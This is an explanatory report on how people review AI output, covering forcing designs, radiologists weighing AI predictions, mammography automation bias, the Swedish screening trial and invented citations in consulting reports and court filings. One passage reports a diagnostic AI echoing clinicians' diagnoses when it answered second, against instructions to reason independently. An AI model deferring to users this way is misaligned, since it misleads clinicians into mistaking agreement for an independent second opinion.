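Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still followed the wrong suggestion about half the time and did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The experiment also gives no reason to think that committing first works better than a short wait.

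Overall accuracy hardly changed. The table implies that when the AI was right, workers in the forcing designs were correct slightly less often, about 67% of the time against 72%. This difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing gains 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and loses five when it is right. It would then improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. An office with a better AI might still want forcing if missed errors do enough harm.

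A commit-first design also takes as long as the unaided judgement, which might be ten seconds an image for tumour content. For longer work, such as extracting data from a medical study, an office would probably have to use the design only for the most important points.

People may not like being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns writing with AI, says users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. Buçinca and colleagues' results were milder. Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their willingness to use the system often averaged 3.62 out of 5, against 3.78 when the suggestion appeared immediately, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, workers who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when its AI was wrong. An office that chooses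 the review tool its reviewers prefer could therefore end up catching fewer errors.

### Whether later studies agree

Later results only partly support the early ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among others.

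*Bias by Necessity* (2026) offers some indirect support for looking at the evidence before an AI's judgement. Its 312 online participants saw a potentially misleading number either before or after the relevant information, then made estimates. Those who saw the number first moved on average about half of the way from it to the true value, compared with about two-thirds for those who saw it afterwards. The number didn't come from an AI, so this is evidence about anchoring in general.

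People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's could also become less willing to change it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, their main evidence and their confidence before they see a language model's output. It leaves open whether this prevents harmful reliance on the model or makes accountants more attached to a wrong answer.

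The Danish experiment helps a little here, because every doctor gave an estimate before seeing a result. Those who then saw a dipstick result changed their estimates by about the right amount, so recording an answer doesn't by itself stop experts from changing their minds. It may still stop them when they already distrust the source of the new information. Testing that would require another group of doctors who saw the AI's result without giving an estimate first.

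Warning people about AI errors takes less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments with a medical setting that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers on the teacher study, is more doubtful, arguing in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that people need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to fail. Megalokonomou says the team is developing a training programme for teachers. A warning didn't protect Skitka's students from their aid's mistakes, so warnings are probably worth giving but not enough on their own.

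In an analysis with many steps, people can commit to decisions at several points. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes an AI-assisted research process in which people make decisions at set points, before they can see the results those decisions lead to. In the heat-pump example, defining a heat pump before the agent calculates a growth rate would also stop the official from choosing the definition that gives the most convenient number. The paper reports that this kind of process can reduce failures, but it includes no observations of how long people spent on each decision or what they looked at.

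A clinician who commits to a diagnosis first can also influence the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a diagnostic system with 70 clinicians, with either the AI or the clinician giving an opinion first. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it went second, despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, and in 3% when the AI did. A clinician could easily mistake that agreement for an independent second opinion. To prevent this, the software has to keep the clinician's answer from the AI until the AI has recorded its own.

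## Radiologists reading scans with and without an AI's prediction

People who form their own view before seeing an AI's answer still have to decide how far to move towards it. This is hard when the person and the AI have studied the same evidence, because their agreement is then less reason to think they are right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's prediction. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy.

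### What the radiologists saw

The radiologists judged past cases from 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. They always saw the X-ray, and Agarwal and colleagues also showed them the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, such as a cloudy area in the lungs, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present. Unless they had ruled it out, they also said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

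The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding, using only the image. The radiologists knew this and had seen 50 examples of its output before they began.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 15 patients' scans in each condition and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, who worked for a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients' scans in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' scans without the AI and then again with it. The last two groups judged the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could measure how much it changed each radiologist's judgement.

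Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues built their own standard for the correct answer. Five chest specialists from Mount Sinai read every case with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with these specialists, who could be wrong.

### Accurate predictions that didn't help

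The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. When one patient had a finding and another didn't, the AI gave the higher probability to the patient with the finding about 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own judgement would have done so 88% of the time, so the radiologists' judgement could have improved on the AI's prediction alone.

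Seeing the AI's prediction shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probability and the AI's by 18%. But it didn't bring them significantly closer to the specialists' standard, and it made them about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The specialists had read the history too, which may account for part of that improvement.

The average effect of the AI's predictions combines benefit in some cases with harm in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was there.

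The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues based the standard on the other participants' readings instead of the specialists', the AI fell from the 78th percentile to between the 43rd and 48th, making it roughly an average reader. The finding that AI help brought no benefit on average is more reliable, because it held up under the alternative standards.

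*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the same radiologists' judgements on 15 findings instead of the two main ones. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, high partly because most findings are absent in most patients. Radiologists who were less accurate alone gained more from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. A typical difference between radiologists on either measure changed the gain by less than one percentage point, and the result for confidence wasn't statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses. These results would therefore give a hospital little help in deciding which radiologists should use the AI.

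### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the results with a model of how a radiologist decides. Let $p$ be the radiologist's probability that a finding is present, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing a finding. The radiologist recommends treatment or follow-up if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}$$

The participants' choices imply that a typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss. The odds must then be above 1 to 2, or a probability above 33%.

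The next step is how the AI's prediction changes the odds:

$$\log O_{\text{new}} = d \log O_{\text{own}} + b \log L_{\text{AI}}$$

$O_{\text{own}}$ is the odds based on everything the radiologist knows without the AI. $L_{\text{AI}}$ is the likelihood ratio the radiologist attributes to the AI's prediction, which is how many times more likely that prediction is if the finding is present than if it's absent. The weights $d$ and $b$ measure how much the radiologist relies on each. Someone who reasoned perfectly would give both a weight of 1 and count only what the prediction adds to what they already know.

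People go wrong on that last requirement. Suppose a finding has prior odds of 1 to 4, and the radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. The odds become 1 to 1. The AI then gives a prediction which, taken alone, also has a likelihood ratio of 4. But the prediction is based on the same shadow, so suppose it has a ratio of only 1.5 given what the radiologist has already seen.

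| | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reads the X-ray | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| After the radiologist reads it | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| After counting the AI's ratio of 4 as independent | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| After counting only the 1.5 it adds | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Agarwal and colleagues use a broader term, "signal dependence neglect". The Danish doctors who changed their estimates after a redundant dipstick result made much the same mistake.

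Agarwal and colleagues compared versions of the model and found that radiologists behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, and also gave it too little weight. The estimate for $b$ was 0.26, against 0.88 for $d$. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would arrive at 59%, which is almost exactly right because the two errors happen to cancel.

They often don't cancel. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, a radiologist thinks this patient's probability is 30%, and the AI also says 30%. On its own, the AI's 30% is concerning because it is twice the usual rate. But if the AI normally gives a much higher figure for sick patients whose X-rays look this suspicious, 30% is mildly reassuring. If it has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 for someone who has seen the image, the radiologist's probability should fall to 23%. A radiologist with the estimated weights moves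 to 37% instead, crosses the 33% threshold and orders a follow-up that the evidence doesn't support.

Underweighting alone can't explain the harm from uncertain predictions. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight but correctly judges what it adds will adjust their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. If that adjustment changes their decision, the new decision is the better one. AI help would therefore never do harm if underweighting were the only error, so the harm from uncertain predictions is the main evidence that radiologists also double-count the evidence they share with the AI.

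The data fit this model fairly well. The researchers estimate that treating the AI's evidence as independent pushes a radiologist the wrong way in 22.5% of assessments, and AI help increased the average error in those assessments by about four percentage points. In the quarter of assessments where the model predicts a clear benefit, AI help reduced the error by 9.5 points. In the remaining half, where the model makes no firm prediction, the error rose by about three points. These effects almost cancel when weighted by each group's share of assessments.

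The researchers hadn't registered this modelling in advance, and they had to infer what each radiologist saw in an X-ray from the probabilities they reported. The finding that uncertain predictions made radiologists worse doesn't depend on this modelling.

### Sending each case to a person or to the AI

If radiologists combine the two sources badly, a hospital might do better by not asking them to. It could use the AI's prediction to decide who should judge a case: the AI alone, a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or a radiologist who does. Agarwal and colleagues pick whichever has the lowest total cost:

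$$m \times V(s) + C$$

Here $s$ is the AI's prediction, and $V(s)$ is the average harm from mistakes on cases with that prediction, measured in missed findings. $m$ is the cost of a missed finding in dollars, and $C$ is the cost of the reader's time. They set $C$ at $10 for a radiologist, with or without the AI, and zero for the AI alone.

Showing a radiologist the AI's prediction is worthwhile only if it leads them to make fewer mistakes, because the radiologist costs the same either way. They make more mistakes when they see an uncertain prediction, so they should read those cases unaided. Seeing the prediction helps them when the AI is confident that a finding is absent, but in those cases the AI makes even fewer mistakes alone and takes none of their time. It is therefore rarely best to have a radiologist read a scan with the AI's prediction.

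For an uncertain case, the hospital also has to decide whether a radiologist's reading is worth $10. If radiologists working alone avoid the equivalent of five missed findings per 100 such cases, their readings are worth the money only if a missed finding costs more than $200.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how to divide cases between radiologists and an AI when checking scans for cloudy areas in the lungs. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having unaided radiologists read every scan, this policy leads to fewer costly mistakes and saves time worth $4.90 a case.

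If radiologists reasoned perfectly, they could disregard a useless prediction, so showing them the AI's prediction would never do harm and no case would need an unaided reader. The argument for having radiologists read without the AI therefore depends on their continuing to make these mistakes.

The result also depends on treating one finding at a time. If the AI decides whether the lungs are cloudy but a radiologist still has to check the image for a broken rib, the radiologist saves little time. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI found difficult. And if the AI performs like an average radiologist, as it did under the alternative standard, it should probably decide fewer cases. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to generative AI.

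Someone evaluating an agent's report can see which sources it cites and discount the ones they have already read, whereas a radiologist sees only a number from CheXpert. This difference seems important for written analysis.

The policy also has no evaluator. Hiding the AI's answer keeps the radiologist's judgement independent, but nobody checks that judgement or the cases the AI decides. A hospital would have to audit a sample of both. Relying on AI alone has precedent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which an autonomous system screened 900 diabetic patients for eye disease. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease, which met its American regulatory targets.

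### How general is the result?

Later work supports automating the cases where the AI is confident more clearly than it supports hiding predictions from people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment on fact-checking. People again gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest with the AI's full prediction, but showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automation.

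How much the AI and the person share may explain why hiding the prediction helps in one setting and not in another. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse a person who treats the AI's information as independent when some of it isn't, and ask what happens as the AI improves:

| Overlap between the AI's information and the person's | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
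|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI, then AI alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone, then person with AI, then AI alone |
| High | Person alone, then AI alone |

In this model, the AI always ends up working alone if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. The assumption that people won't learn may be too pessimistic. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities, or training AI systems to focus on information that the person isn't already using. An AI system trained that way might be less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist. An office could try something similar by asking an agent to look for evidence against a draft's conclusion in sources that the evaluator hasn't read.

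The radiologists' results are consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. This is a demanding comparison, and people with AI usually did better than people without it. The experiments also predate current agents.

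*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites the meta-analysis and gives a mathematical reason for pessimism. Suppose all you have is a probability from each of two forecasters, and each one's probabilities are right on average. The theorem shows that no fixed rule for combining them is reliable in every situation unless it practically always follows the same forecaster. The paper suggests that the other forecaster step in only for obvious cases. The theorem assumes that you know nothing about how the forecasters' information overlaps, so an office with records of past cases can do better.

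The more recent medical evidence is mixed. Sánchez's review finds that AI improved doctors' performance in well-defined detection tasks, such as spotting growths during a colonoscopy. The review found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Writing or evaluating a market report seems closer to open-ended diagnosis than to detection.

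### How people can underweight an AI and still show automation bias

The estimate that radiologists gave the AI a weight of only 0.26 seems to contradict the evidence of automation bias from Skitka's students and others. This is partly because Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI's evidence more weight than one's own across all cases, while most other researchers count how often someone accepts a wrong answer. A radiologist who gives the AI little weight can still accept a wrong answer when their own estimate is close to the threshold, and counting shared evidence twice makes this more likely.

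Habit may matter too. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists used the AI for a few sessions. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 real scans as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

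The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned the AI was usually right, or that they stopped checking so carefully. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the AI. The original diagnosis could have been wrong in those cases, though treatment may have cleared some of the clots. The number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled, and patients' death rate didn't change.

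An AI can also change what a person looks at. The model leaves this out by assuming that radiologists get the same information from an X-ray whether or not they see the AI's prediction. That assumption may have been roughly true in the experiment, where radiologists took slightly longer with the AI, but it wasn't true in a 2026 study of mammograms.

### Looking less when the AI finds nothing

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment in which Adnan Taib of the University of Nottingham and colleagues tracked the eye movements of radiologists reading 60 mammograms with and without an AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cases in which it had marked something harmless.

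Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% (about ten) without the AI and 39% (five or six) with it. With the AI, readers also paused to look at fewer points on the image, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. Missing these cancers was an omission error, and difficulty alone didn't cause the misses with the AI, because the median reader detected more of the same cancers without it.

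The eye movements are weaker evidence of why detection fell. The rate of pauses fell by only 6%, while the detection rate fell by nearly half. The drop in pauses may also be partly a result of missing the cancer, since people stop to look at something suspicious when they notice it. If a clean result made readers less careful in general, they would probably search less in healthy patients too, because they can't know which clean results are wrong. Taib and colleagues found no change in search when the AI was right, but their experiment had few healthy patients with a clean result, so it may have failed to detect one.

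False alarms from the AI did not lower performance in the same way. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the patients the AI had wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when they read without it. Hall takes this as a sign of healthy scepticism, although readers still raised concerns about most of these patients. The researchers' summary, *Automation bias in action* (2026), recommends taking the drop in performance into account when setting the threshold at which the AI marks something. A more sensitive setting would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but reading would take longer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers spent 34 seconds on images with four or more marks and 25 seconds on images with none.

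*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an earlier eye-tracking study, found the opposite effect on accuracy. Radiologists found cancer more accurately with AI support, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Both effects on accuracy make sense if the AI directs attention, since accuracy would then depend on whether it marks the right place.

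The overall effect therefore depends on how often the AI misses something. Suppose that AI help raises the detection rate by ten percentage points for the cancers it marks, and lowers it by 32 points, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment, for those it doesn't. If $q$ is the share of cancers that the AI misses, readers find more cancers overall as long as

$$10(1-q) > 32q$$

That is true if the AI misses fewer than about 24% of cancers. The ten points are only an illustration, but they show how a reader can become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes while patients as a group do better. They also show the risk if the AI gets worse without anyone noticing, for instance after a software update. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own patients' images.

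### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI-supported reading can work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main results in *The Lancet* in January. European guidelines recommend two readers, according to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), but double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time and still misses cancers.

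The AI gave each examination a risk score. Examinations with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two. The AI also supported the radiologists' search for cancer while they read. A radiologist read every examination, so the AI never cleared a woman on its own.

This table combines Gommers and colleagues' results with the detection rates that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the trial:

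| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The 80.5% is the cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Radiologists also did 44% less reading.

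The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but the fall in interval cancers wasn't. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading wouldn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and the confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of those cancers might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding them would raise the detection rate without helping anyone. This is less worrying because the improvement was in invasive cancers, not the earliest, non-invasive kind. But as Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

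The trial's main lesson for separation is that a second human reader isn't always necessary. The 44% cut in reading implies that most women had only one radiologist, whose judgement wasn't independent of the AI's, yet the screening programme found more cancers. This is evidence against a rule that every AI result needs two people. It is consistent with the findings of Taib and colleagues, who chose 14 cancers that their AI had missed. If such misses are rare, a low detection rate for them does limited damage, as the errors-left formula in the section on arguments suggests.

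The trial can't show which part of the arrangement helped, because the two groups differed in how many radiologists read each mammogram, how those radiologists were allocated, and whether they had AI support. Nobody tested having a lone radiologist record a judgement before seeing the AI's marks, or having two radiologists read every examination with AI support. The Swedish programme only partly resembled Agarwal and colleagues' policy. Both used the AI's score to decide where people should spend their time, but the programme gave AI support to radiologists who would mostly have read without it under the policy.

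*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a discussion meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Three readings worked better than the conventional method. With this arrangement, a clean AI result can't make the radiologists search less carefully, but both still have to read every mammogram, so it doesn't save time as the Swedish programme did.

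The Swedish approach may also erode radiologists' skills over time, which a two-year trial would not reveal. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors who had routinely used AI became worse at finding growths without it. The share of examinations in which they found one fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared periods before and after the AI was introduced, so another change may explain the decline. If the loss of skill is real, a radiologist who has relied on the AI for years will be less able to catch the cancers it misses.

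## Consulting reports, court filings and papers with invented sources

Unlike the researchers in the previous sections, most offices don't know which answers are wrong, so an error that a reviewer misses is usually discovered only if an outsider notices it. Since 2023, outsiders have found many documents that cite books, articles or court cases that don't exist, a mistake that language models are prone to make. Reviewers at consulting firms, law firms and scientific conferences have all missed invented sources, which should be among the easiest errors to catch because anyone can search for a title.

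### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, to review an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

SightsIn Plus credits Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, with finding the errors. According to GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text and invented citations, he came across a reference to a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford and knew at once that it didn't exist. On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked the government about the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has released the journalist's email,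 which lists two books that Crawford never wrote, one of them cited on five pages, and an apparently non-existent article by another academic. A fourth source was real, but Deloitte's report gave it the wrong title and used it to justify a point about software design, when the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

Five days later the journalist sent more. The report quoted a "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a federal court order. The judge's name is Davies, the order has no such paragraphs, and the quoted words appear nowhere in it.

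Deloitte said in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025) that, after finishing the analysis, its team had used generative AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the AI their full source list and draft citations, so they weren't asking it to find sources. The team may have seen this as clerical work that needed little checking. The models Deloitte names, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are now old, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

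Deloitte stated in its letter that staff had been trained to compare AI output with source material, and that they reviewed the output and corrected some errors but not all. The client also looked at the footnotes. Another set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) includes an email that an official sent three days before the final report, listing 12 formatting problems, of which nine concern broken links and three concern page numbers. So someone had clicked on the links, but that check couldn't detect an invented book cited without a link.

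In October Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised to the department in a letter that describes the review rather differently. Deloitte (2025) accepted that the firm hadn't followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The letters don't identify the reviewer, or state whether that person had helped write the report or how long they had to review it. The case therefore shows that review failed, but it doesn't show that a separate evaluator failed, because there may not have been one. Auditors of listed companies need a separate quality reviewer, but that rule doesn't cover a consulting report like this.

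When the citations are checked matters as much as who checks them. Because the AI did the formatting last, anyone who had checked the sources earlier would not have seen the final version. The same could happen to the heat-pump report if the official asks the agent to tidy the footnotes after her colleague has approved it. Someone has to check the citations after the last AI edit, however trivial the edit seems.

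The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract. It also complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without disclosing that AI had caused them. Deloitte refunded the money. Its Chief Risk Officer directed a second review, and the firm issued a corrected report in September with the same findings and recommendations.

Deloitte may be right that the findings still stand, since they rest largely on the system's code and the department's records. The replacement sources are less reassuring. The department's spreadsheet shows that Deloitte replaced the invented article, supposedly about social security, by offering a real one by the same academic about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Even if a source found later supports a sentence, the writer didn't base the sentence on it.

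That spreadsheet records the department's attempt to check every source, but the checking was inconsistent. The report cited an Ombudsman's investigation as number 3 of 2017 when it was number 2. The checker flagged the wrong number twice and marked the same citation "accurate" the third time. GPTZero counted 19 invented citations out of 141 in the whole report.

### Four more cases at consulting firms

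Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem a few weeks later. Fortune (2025) reports that the *Independent*, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in the firm's 526-page report on the province's health workforce. The report cited made-up papers to support some of its cost-effectiveness analysis and credited real researchers with work they hadn't done.

GPTZero found most of the later cases. It has an interest in finding errors, while the firms have the opposite interest, and it ended its investigation of PwC by inviting readers to try its citation checker. But it publishes its verdict on individual citations, so others can repeat the work, and the *Financial Times* verified its findings about KPMG and PwC. Its counts are less certain than its examples because they depend on how it defines a hallucination.

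KPMG published a report on AI agents and customer service in October 2025. In June 2026 GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of its 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 had a false title or other wrong details but seemed to point to a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace. So this was mostly not a case of sources that didn't exist. GPTZero also judged whether each of the 33 sources it could identify supported KPMG's claim. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this table:

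| Citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The accurate citations were no better supported than the garbled ones, although five is a very small number. A reviewer who only confirmed that each source existed would have missed the worse problem of sources that did not support the claims. For example, KPMG cited a customer story about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, but the "agents" in the story are people. This resembles the conceptual errors that online workers mostly missed in the emissions experiment, because the right word appears but has a different meaning.

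The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* reports that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them. Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI*, also notes the *Financial Times*'s verification. KPMG took the report down and began a review, according to Page (2026) in *KPMG's AI report turns into a demo of AI hallucinations*. KPMG likely used an AI referencing tool, but GPTZero only infers this from the pattern of mistakes.

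The July 2026 case involved four reports by PwC's Middle East firm. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a later instalment of the same series, GPTZero counted only four citations that met its definition of invented, including an article on air quality in Riyadh that does not appear in the journal. Again, the reports' claims were worse than their citations. One report described four national governments as users of a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse, but GPTZero found no evidence that any of them used it. Another put the number of public charging points in China at 13 million. The cited source gives 3.58 million, and 13 million is roughly the number of electric cars sold there since 2010. According to International Accounting Bulletin, PwC Middle East told the *Financial Times* that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". One web address in the footnotes ends with a tag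 that ChatGPT adds to its links, which is unusually direct evidence that PwC's staff used AI, although somebody could have used ChatGPT just to find that page.

In the Accenture case the firm accepts the errors but denies that AI made them. Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) gives GPTZero's counts for three papers:

| Paper | Publisher or authors | Citations flagged |
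|---|---|---|
| Agriculture policy | Accenture's African arm and IE University | 15 of 89 |
| *ContextEcho* | Accenture researchers, not an official publication | 7 of 102 |
| *Authenticity Debt* | Accenture researchers, not an official publication | 9 of 54 |

Accenture told the *Financial Times* that it had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations in the agriculture paper, which it would correct and republish. It declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion. IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources.

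GPTZero's definition covers real publications with a wrong date or author as well as sources that don't exist. Tech Times therefore warns against describing the 31 as proven inventions, although its own headline calls them fake. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) likewise has a headline about "as many as 15 fictitious citations". People made bibliographic mistakes long before language models existed, and citation software makes them too. But the agriculture paper had more wrong with it than a date. It claimed that AI had improved the detection of a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1% accuracy, and GPTZero found that the cited study was about Africa.

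Whether a person or an AI put that claim in makes little difference to who should review a report, because a reviewer who opened the study would have caught it either way. The cause matters more to a firm deciding what to fix. Accenture has refused to explain its finding, so outsiders cannot judge whether it looked for the cause in the right part of its process.

Errors like these can also spoil later checks. GPTZero shows three AI tools, from Perplexity, OpenAI and Google, repeating false claims from one of the PwC reports. An evaluator who asks a chatbot to confirm a figure may get an answer based on the same report he is checking.

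### Court filings, where someone wants to find the mistake

A consulting firm's client usually wants to use the report, whereas a lawyer's opponent wants the filing to fail and will look up its cases in order to answer them. Lawyers also have an ethical duty to ensure that what they submit is accurate, even if they use AI (Carrier Management, 2026). Some courts have made this duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires filings to include verification that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

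In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, apologized to a judge for AI hallucinations in an emergency motion it had filed in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). The firm had a policy on using AI and a separate process for reviewing citations. In a letter to the judge, a senior partner admitted that the lawyers hadn't followed the policy and that the citation review hadn't found the errors. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them.

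Both firms had competent lawyers and access to the same law reports, so skill probably doesn't explain the difference. Sullivan & Cromwell's reviewers were checking a colleague's urgent work, and every error they found would have delayed it, whereas Boies Schiller could use any error against the other side. An office can't easily reproduce that incentive. It could assign someone to argue against an important report, but that person would have to gain something from succeeding.

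The opponent's check happens after filing, so it limits the damage but doesn't prevent the mistake. It also requires a capable opponent. The researcher and law lecturer Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. Of the 50 newest entries in a May 2026 copy, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Someone without a lawyer has no colleague to review a filing, and if the other side has no lawyer either, the judge may be the only person able to spot an invented case.

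Judges can also miss invented sources, or use AI themselves. One entry lists both a prosecutor and a judge as users. Georgia's supreme court set aside the trial court's order in that case and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

The database had 712 cases in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 in May 2026. By 10 October the total had roughly tripled from December to 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-technology vendor. The database grew by about five cases a day both before and after May, with little sign of speeding up.

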